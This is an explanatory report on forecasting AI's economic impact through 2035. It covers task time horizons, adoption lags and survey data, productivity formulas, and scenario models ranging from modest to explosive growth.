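In METR's data, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model can nearly always succeed at tasks of a length where its predecessor nearly always failed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this a crashing wave and contrasts it with a rising tide, in which AI gradually improves at tasks of every length and workers have more time to see the change coming.

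To find out which is more common, the team at MIT took 6,648 tasks that involve some text from the US government's database of occupations. An AI system wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted them. People with experience of each occupation then gave the results 60,845 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without changes.

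The models reached that standard 60% of the time. Their success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that took ten times as long, a decline about a quarter as steep as in METR's data. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

On this evidence, the length of task that AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. This fast doubling is consistent with gradual improvement, because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. A gain of about 2 percentage points is enough to double the length of task at which a model succeeds 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

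If this continues, they project that by 2030 the best models will succeed at 88–97% of such tasks by a minimally acceptable standard, and at 78–91% by a standard above the average worker's. They call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

The tasks were also easier than real work in some ways. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, so the models never had to search through files, ask a colleague what the client wanted or change course halfway through. Answers were limited to 700 words, which seems too short for a task that takes a person several days. These restrictions may help explain why longer tasks weren't much harder. Workers also estimated how long each task would take without doing it, although Mertens and colleagues calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference from METR's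 results.

They began with 18,786 tasks and set aside the 37% in which they expected AI to save little or no time. If all tasks took equally long, even perfect performance on the rest would make work only about 2.7 times faster.

Gradual improvement on separate tasks could still lead to a sudden improvement on whole jobs. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks and nobody checks the results. If AI succeeds at each task 70% of the time, it finishes the job without an error less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per task it does so 12% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. Someone who judged the AI only by finished jobs would see little progress as its success rate per task rose from 70% to 90%, then much more as it rose from 90% to 99%.

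## Estimating how fast AI is put to use

A ten-year forecast depends on the lag between when AI can first do something and when its use changes the economy. If the lag is ten years, the effects in 2036 will come from the AI of 2026. If it is two years, they will come from the AI of 2034, whose time horizon would be about 30,000 times longer than that of 2026's AI even on METR's slowest trend.

To estimate the lag, a forecaster can record when a single use of AI reaches each of several stages. For drafting contracts, the stages might be when a model first drafts them well enough, when half of law firms have tried it, when half use it for most of their contracts, and when half have changed their staffing and prices to suit. News reports often treat widespread trials of AI as evidence that firms have already reorganised around it.

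The share of businesses that use AI at all can be much larger than the share that use it often or have fully integrated it. Among the small businesses in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 88% have tried AI, 74% use it at least occasionally and 44% use it often. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. It found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

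### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for a long lag. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so they expect AI to matter a great deal, but over decades. They divide AI's progress into four stages. The table's examples, measures and obstacles come from Narayanan's slides for the paper.

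| Stage | What happens | Example | Measure | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products with those methods | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps professionals | AI can do a task, but not reliably |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
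| Diffusion | Use spreads, and society adapts to it | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Faster invention doesn't remove the obstacles at the other stages. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect gradual effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. So neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, and a steep trend in time horizons isn't evidence against it.

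Slow adoption can hold back the earlier stages too. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to try each version cautiously on real roads to collect the data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable uses of AI to be more like driving than chess. Much of what a company's staff know isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time.

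They expect the longest lags where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 ways institutions use software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these institutions still used statistical methods that are decades old. A tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of the danger of using something more complicated. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting the doctor's own diagnosis.

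The list of 50 uses is weaker evidence than the sepsis tool. Complex models often predict little better than simple ones on records of this kind, so some institutions may have kept the old methods because the new ones offered no improvement.

Many people who use AI use it only rarely, even where the stakes are low. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive, this adds between 0.125% and 0.875% to labour productivity.

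Narayanan and Kapoor offer several predictions that could show whether they are right, and their newsletter adds the last one here:

- AI will continue to spread slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences.
- AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.
- AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.
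- More and more of people's work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.
- The world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025.

The predictions about elections and persuasion concern what AI can do, so they are of little use for estimating the lag. If AI beat the best human forecasters next year, governments could still take decades to rely on it. The persuasion test is also strict. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to experiments in which AI persuades people to give £20 to charity, because people often do that anyway.

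The prediction about high-stakes work matters most for the 2030s, but it has no number or date. A forecaster would have to add them, for example by predicting that in 2035 AI will make fewer than 5% of American cancer diagnoses without a doctor's review.

General adoption figures can't show how fast AI is being put to high-stakes use, because they also count routine work. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 27.6% of American healthcare and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The healthcare figure covers paperwork as well as medicine. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, and for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

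### Electricity and computers

Economists call inventions with a very wide range of uses general-purpose technologies. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (where GPT stands for this term, not OpenAI's models), Hanson argues that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganise their work and build other things to go with the new technology.

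Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened.

Factory owners had good reason to wait before switching to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts from the shaft drove every machine. Many owners at first simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor, but gained little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order production required. The new layout often required a new building. It also gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to hire and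 train people differently.

David published his study in 1990, when economists were puzzling over why, as Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The American productivity boom came in 1995–2004. The boom began 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, 24 years after Intel released the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and 44 years after the first commercial computers of 1951.

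These dates support a long lag but don't establish its exact length. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a lag of 14 years would put the productivity boom in 2036, and a lag of 44 years would put it in 2066. If we count from the transformer in 2017, the shorter lag would end in 2031. A forecaster who expects large effects by 2036 therefore needs AI to spread about as fast as the personal computer did, by the most favourable count.

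Hanson expects AI to take decades to noticeably affect economic growth or the share of people who work. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he believed the hype of that boom. He doesn't follow the technical details of the current one and thinks he doesn't need to. Ignoring the details protects him from hype, but it also means he would make the same forecast about a technology that really was an exception.

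### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm is a form of investment, and national statistics miss much of it. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show how this omission can make productivity appear to fall before it rises.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and work out how the firm should use AI. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten people are creating something valuable. When they return, the reorganised firm produces 120 units a year. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but this exaggerates the improvement because part of the extra output is the return on two years of uncounted investment. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

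Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied their method to computers. When they included the uncounted investment that went with hardware and software, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because a useless technology would produce them too. Evidence of the investment itself can help distinguish the two cases. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes new survey questions about whether firms have trained staff, adjusted workflows or bought new technology because of AI. The amount of investment also limits how large a gain the dip can hide. If firms spend 1% of their working time on reorganising, the uncounted work could hide a productivity gain of about 1%, but not one of 10%.

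### The case for a shorter lag

AI arrives as software on devices people already own, whereas electrifying a factory meant buying motors and often putting up a new building. In a podcast discussion of AI up to 2040, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI describe how a new ability can become a feature of ChatGPT overnight. They think most people who could use it might learn of it within a year or two, or even within months. AI could also help to install itself by writing the software that connects it to a firm's systems, or by looking through a user's past requests and pointing out which ones it can now handle.

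OpenAI introduced agents called dots in September 2026, and by early December they were on by default for its large corporate customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor object that making a feature available doesn't mean people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their newsletter that the use of reasoning rose dramatically with GPT-5, which decided for itself when to reason. This favours the other side, because OpenAI increased use by removing the need for users to learn when to choose a reasoning model.

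A developer can't so easily remove obstacles outside its own software. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Sevilla and Edelman also disagree about human review. One expects people to insist on a person checking AI's work, while the other thinks the checkers will rarely find anything and will start approving the work unread, until a cheaper competitor does without them.

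In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Newman accepts that history supports Narayanan and Kapoor but suggests two ways AI could be different. Firms had to reorganise around earlier technologies, while a flexible enough AI might adapt to the job as it already exists. Cautious firms might also lose business to bolder ones, such as startups, companies in lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber did with taxi laws. He reduces the disagreement to a prediction that there is no fast route to AI so general that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and a choice that people will keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop.

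A little evidence about the choice comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI use grew. Programmers can undo most mistakes, so this doesn't show that a hospital would do the same. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes the idea that safety concerns will delay the use of advanced AI for decades.

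### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from less than a fifth to more than two-thirds. At the low end, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the Census Bureau's survey to estimate that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025. Most firms are very small, and small firms use AI less, so weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) measures people rather than firms, and estimates that about 41% used generative AI at work in November 2025.

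At the high end, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Its data apparently come from Ramp, a financial technology company whose customers may not be typical.

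The Census survey is the best of these for following change over time, because it is large, nationally representative and repeated every two weeks. But the series has a break in November 2025, when the question changed from whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI "in any business function". An insurer that used AI only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old wording, average use was no higher than 13% in any size of firm by September 2025. Under the new wording, it had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees by October 2026 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Poleg warns in *Firms using AI* against reading the jump between the two series as growth in adoption.

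On the new question alone, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. This was faster than firms had expected. In the surveys up to May, no more than 23% said they would be using AI within six months. Firms have also overestimated growth. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison in which firms in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

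ChatGPT's user numbers look far more dramatic. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for weekly users: 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026. Weekly users quadrupled in the 14 months to October 2025, then grew by half over the following year. In December, OpenAI still put the figure at more than 1.2 billion.

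A weekly user is anyone who opens ChatGPT at least once in a week, whether to plan a holiday or to work with it all day. Occasional and regular use can grow at very different rates. ChatGPT's weekly users more than tripled between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share of working-age Americans who used generative AI every day at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6%, according to a survey in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. Paying customers are a better sign of regular use. OpenAI had about 59 million in February 2026 and more than 100 million by December, a rise of about 70%, while weekly users grew by about a third.

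Large companies are moving beyond trials. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But fewer than four in ten firms reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. A J-curve would produce this pattern, but it could also mean that the agents aren't very useful, or that competition has passed the gains on to customers as lower prices.

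### An adoption curve to 2035

The spread of a new technology often follows an S-curve too, because it runs out of new users. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

*a*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*a*₀ − 1)e^(−*rt*)),

where *a*₀ is the share of firms using AI at the start, *K* is the highest share that will ever use it, and *r* sets the speed. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the Census figure had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If every firm will eventually use AI, the ratio of users to future users rose from 18/82 to 22/78 in two-thirds of a year, so

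*r* = ln((22/78) / (18/82)) / (2/3) = 0.38 per year.

Starting at the end of 2025, this curve reaches 90% by the end of 2035. The assumption that every firm will use AI was a guess, so the table repeats the calculation with lower ceilings. All four curves pass exactly through 18% and 22%.

| Ceiling | After 10 months | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.9% | 27% | 30% | 30% |
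| 50% | 23.0% | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| 75% | 23.1% | 31% | 53% | 71% |
| 100% | 23.1% | 32% | 59% | 90% |

After ten months, the curves are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, a gap probably too small for the survey to detect. By 2035, they differ by 60 points. Small errors in the data also change the forecast. With a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 18.5% to 21.5% would give 79% in 2035, and a rise from 17.5% to 22.5% would give 96%.

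The reading of 24.6% was above all four curves. If the forecaster refits them to the rise from 17.3% to 24.6%, they reach 30%, 50%, 74% and 97% by the end of 2035. The new data make adoption look faster, but the 2035 forecast still depends almost entirely on the ceiling.

Changes in the growth rate are more informative. Logistic growth slows after reaching half its ceiling, so if the ceiling were 30%, growth should have been slowing since adoption passed 15%. But the Census figure rose by 2.5 percentage points between November and early May, then by 4.8 points in the next five months. This is evidence against a ceiling as low as 30%, though a few months of faster growth could be a temporary burst. The ceiling can also rise, because a better or cheaper product may attract firms that have no use for today's.

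Even a correct curve would predict only the share of firms that say they have used AI in the past two weeks. If that share is 90% in 2035, AI could be assisting with 4% or 40% of working hours.

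## Adding up the effect on the economy

If AI assists with 40% of working hours in 2035, its effect on output still depends on how much it saves in those hours. Economists usually combine such figures using a rule that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. It says that when a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about the task's share of output multiplied by the percentage fall in its cost. For example, if a task makes up 5% of output and its cost falls by 20%, TFP rises by about 1%. The rule works for small changes in an economy with competitive markets.

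In 2024, Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI with this formula:

TFP gain = share of output in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour share.

An exposed task is one that AI could do or substantially speed up. The formula includes the labour share because AI saves on wages but not on buildings and machines. If wages make up 53.5% of a task's cost, a 27% saving on wages cuts the total cost by about 14%.

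Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula a few months later. The table takes both sets of inputs from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The table's last column shows what Acemoglu's ten-year forecast becomes if he replaces one of his four inputs with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's forecast with this input changed |
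|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10.3** | |

Out of every $1,000 of output, Acemoglu counts $200 as exposed to AI and $46 as worth automating within ten years. Wages make up $24.60 of that $46, and AI saves 27% of those wages, or $6.64. Aghion and Bunel count $600 as exposed and end with a saving of $68.40. All four of their inputs are higher than his, each by a factor of three or less, and multiplying them together produces a tenfold gap.

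Even the larger forecast, Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain in TFP, would not remake the economy. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, notes that they multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get the long-run gain in labour productivity, because higher productivity also leads firms to invest more. That makes the gain in labour productivity about 10%. If income per person would have grown by 22% over the decade without AI, it would grow by about 34% with it, well below the 50% in the illustrative forecast for 2036.

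### Evidence on the inputs

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the first three inputs. The labour share is easier to measure and hardly affects the gap.

Acemoglu's 20% figure for exposed tasks comes from ratings that researchers published in 2023, and it now looks low as a measure of what AI could do. Mertens and colleagues expected AI to save a useful amount of time on 63% of the tasks in the US government's database, though this figure doesn't weight tasks by their value. People use AI for far fewer tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of tasks that AI affected in mid-2026 at 14%. This figure comes from records of what people use Anthropic's model Claude for at work, and it gives half weight to tasks that Claude only assists with. It is probably too low, because it leaves out tasks for which people rarely use Claude, even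 if they use other AI products for them.

Acemoglu's weakest input is the 23% for tasks worth automating. It comes from a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images. Firms often have to pay for a custom system to use computer vision, but a language model can do many different tasks without one, so more tasks may be worth automating. However, Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI in only 10% of the cases where they could have. This is partly a guess. They started from the share of firms that use AI and lowered it because these firms use AI for only some of their work.

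Trials support a cost saving of about Acemoglu's 27% or more. Korinek and colleagues take productivity gains of 35–57% per task from trials and leading firms, which would cut costs by 26–36%. Conversations with Claude suggest a far larger gain, with tasks done about five times faster. However, savings on one task may not lead to equal savings on the finished product. The programmers on GitHub, for example, wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Acemoglu also expects smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn, which lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

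Putting the mid-2026 figures into the formula, with a middling gain per task, gives

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.3%.

The 0.35 is a logarithm and corresponds to a productivity gain of 42%. On these figures, AI produced almost half of the gain Acemoglu predicted for ten years within about two years of his forecast. This is some evidence that his forecast was too low, but the 10% is too uncertain to be conclusive, and a 0.3% gain is too small to detect in the official TFP figures.

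### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on things the economy already does. If AI helps a company design a drug that nobody could have designed before, the formula counts the researchers' saved time but not the value of the drug. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that its own forecast also leaves out new products and better quality.

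The calculation also leaves out most of the benefit of reorganising work. A similar calculation for electricity in 1900 might have included what a factory saved by replacing its steam engine, but not the larger gain from later changing its layout.

The inputs also become outdated as AI improves, because they reflect what AI could do at the time of measurement. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used the formula to forecast only five years ahead, instead of Acemoglu's ten, because the formula doesn't capture long-term transformation. A forecaster can raise the inputs to allow for better AI, but then the result depends on an uncertain forecast of AI's abilities and use.

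These omissions make the formula's forecasts too low. But Acemoglu points out that the formula also leaves out new uses of AI that may reduce welfare by doing more harm than good. For instance, if a company used AI to make its advertising more manipulative, GDP might rise even though people were worse off.

A second method in *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) partly avoids the omissions by comparing AI with earlier technology booms, which included new products and reorganised firms. Productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year if AI matched the electricity boom in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s. But both technologies were among the most successful in history, and both comparisons use the years when productivity was growing fastest. Counting from 1882, when Edison's power station opened, would give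 a much lower figure for electricity's first decade.

### Baumol's effect

Hulten's rule uses today's shares of spending, which change as AI makes some things cheaper. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol studied what happens when one part of the economy becomes more productive and the rest doesn't. People often end up spending a smaller share of their money on the part that improved, so further improvements there add less and less to total growth.

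Farming is the standard example of a sector that shrinks as a share of the economy when its output gets cheaper. *On not feeling the AGI* describes how agriculture fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, but computing has added much less to economic growth than this rate would suggest because its price has fallen so far. People still want electricity and travel across town, which have improved more slowly.

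Suppose an economy spends half its money on work that AI can automate and half on work that it can't, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. When the automated work becomes cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total. If the automated half becomes *X* times as productive, its share of spending falls to 1/(1 + √*X*), and total output rises to 4/(1 + 1/√*X*)² times its original level.

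| Productivity of the automated half | Its share of spending | Total output | Total output if the shares had stayed equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 33% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 16 times | 20% | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 100 times | 9% | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4 times | Unlimited |

The drag is small for a 4-fold gain and negligible for gains like Acemoglu's, but a forecaster who ignored it for a 100-fold gain would overestimate total output by a factor of three. The drag also depends on AI never learning to do the other half of the work. If AI keeps taking over new kinds of work, spending can move to goods that AI will soon make cheaper too.

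### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 through a research institute at Anthropic, which sells AI. They present three scenarios without saying how likely each is.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only tasks in these occupations. The other group includes builders, drivers and cooks. The model doesn't include advanced robots, which is the main reason its scenarios end in 2030. When AI does a task alone, the money that paid the worker goes to the owners of capital, but when it helps a worker do the task, the worker keeps the job. Workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly in the other group, and switching takes time.

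| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
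| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 30% × 40% = 12% of the economy's tasks. Multiplying this by the gain per task and by the labour share, much as in Acemoglu's formula, gives a TFP gain of about 3%. The GDP gain is far larger, at 8.3%, because automation makes capital more useful, and by 2030 the economy has 14% more of it. The 8.3% is therefore not comparable with Acemoglu's 0.66%, which is a TFP gain. The modest scenario is closest to his forecast, with about the same TFP gain in six years as he expects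 in ten.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. If AI's reach and use follow the S-curves in the model, AI will do about 2%, 4% or 7% of the economy's tasks by the end of 2027, depending on the scenario, up from 1.4% in mid-2026. The economy's performance so far is therefore consistent with all three.

Growth in the substantial scenario is 5.4%, compared with 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, growth is just fast enough for MacAskill's side to win the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. Workers' total income in that scenario is only 0.5% higher than without AI, because lower pay and fewer jobs in offices offset higher pay for builders and drivers. Capital owners' income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost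 income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that governments have never made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

The results also depend on assumptions that have little to do with AI. If investment responds weakly to higher returns, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and average wages end up 9% lower than without AI. If investment responds without limit, GDP rises by 43% and average wages by 30%. How easily wages fall affects whether cognitive workers mostly lose pay or lose jobs. If wages adjust instantly, their pay drops by 42%, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay falls much less, but 24% are unemployed.

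Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new occupations. They fed the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. But opinions varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

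Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms that remain open after eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, that speed-up adds less than 1% to output by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

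### From 0.07 points to 30%

The published forecasts in Cunningham's collection vary widely. Besides the IMF's and Penn Wharton's, the collection includes forecasts from the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the bank Goldman Sachs, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which serves central banks), and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The highest forecast comes from GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025.

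| Forecast | What it covers | Effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | US productivity and GDP | +0.15 points |
| IMF | European productivity | +0.2 points |
| OECD, 2024 | US TFP | +0.25–0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity | +0.68–1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | +1.5 points |
| BIS | Total output | +2.5 points |
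| Korinek and Suh | Output, if AI can do all work within 20 years | About 18% in total |
| GATE | World output by 2035 | About 30% in total |

Some of these forecasts measure TFP and others GDP, which usually rises by more. Cunningham lists the last two as additions to growth, but the passages he quotes describe total growth rates. The Korinek and Suh figure also depends on an assumption about AI that most of the other forecasters don't make.

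The low forecasts also share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The IMF's forecast uses Acemoglu's formula with almost identical inputs, and Penn Wharton's uses the same assumption as Acemoglu's that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. If the computer-vision study behind that figure is a poor guide to language models, all three forecasts are probably too low.

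In GATE, by contrast, investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the increase can go into more computing power. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

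Unlike real investors, the planner knows that the investment will pay off. In the model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly four-fifths of what the United States produces in a year. Actual investment was far smaller, so the real economy was off the model's path from the start. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive, and that the model could be wrong. Its creators designed it for "qualitative insights" rather than precise predictions.

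### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but they think growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. They don't shift their spending to messy jobs, services they want from a human being, or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
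3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

If, for illustration, each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be only a 17% chance that all five held. They aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also spread faster. Still, a forecaster who finds each assumption plausible should check how likely all five are to hold together.

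The assumption about spending is Baumol's effect again, which has long slowed growth. The assumption about buyers looks shakier in the extreme scenario, where nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. They would have to spend or invest it, and firms might not build new capacity if they doubted that anyone would buy the output. Cyberattacks are a less convincing obstacle, because a constant annual loss would make the economy smaller but wouldn't keep reducing its growth. To do that, the damage would have to grow every year.

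The best reply to Moll and Imas is that growth could exceed 10% without all five if automation spreads quickly enough through a large part of the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% even though AI does only 30% of the economy's tasks and the general stock of ideas is 0.6% larger than it would otherwise be. In GATE, growth also becomes very fast long before AI can do everything.

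This reply is more convincing for a few years of fast growth than for a lasting change. Growth in the extreme scenario comes from a rapid rise in the amount of work AI does, which has to slow once AI has taken over most cognitive work. The scenario also requires the capital stock to be 56% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. And it assumes large improvements in AI, which Anthropic thinks would probably require AI that improves itself, so it doesn't show that automated research is unnecessary.

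Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a more general case for growth about ten times faster than today's. In most economic models, doubling the workforce and the capital stock roughly doubles output. If more researchers also produce more ideas, output can more than double. Today, the economy can't use its extra output to produce more workers. If AI systems did the work, it could spend some of that output on more of them, and they would produce still more output and ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none decisively rules out such growth. Even so, according to a later summary of their work, they think it has only about even odds of happening by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

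In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also argues that such an acceleration would have precedents. Growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, and several countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing technologies, which the richest country can't do. Explosive growth would continue the older historical pattern if we compare growth rates by ratio, but it would be unprecedented if we compare them by percentage points. A rise from 0.3% to 3% and a rise from 3% to 30% are both tenfold, but the first adds 2.7 percentage points and the second adds 27.

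### What economists expect

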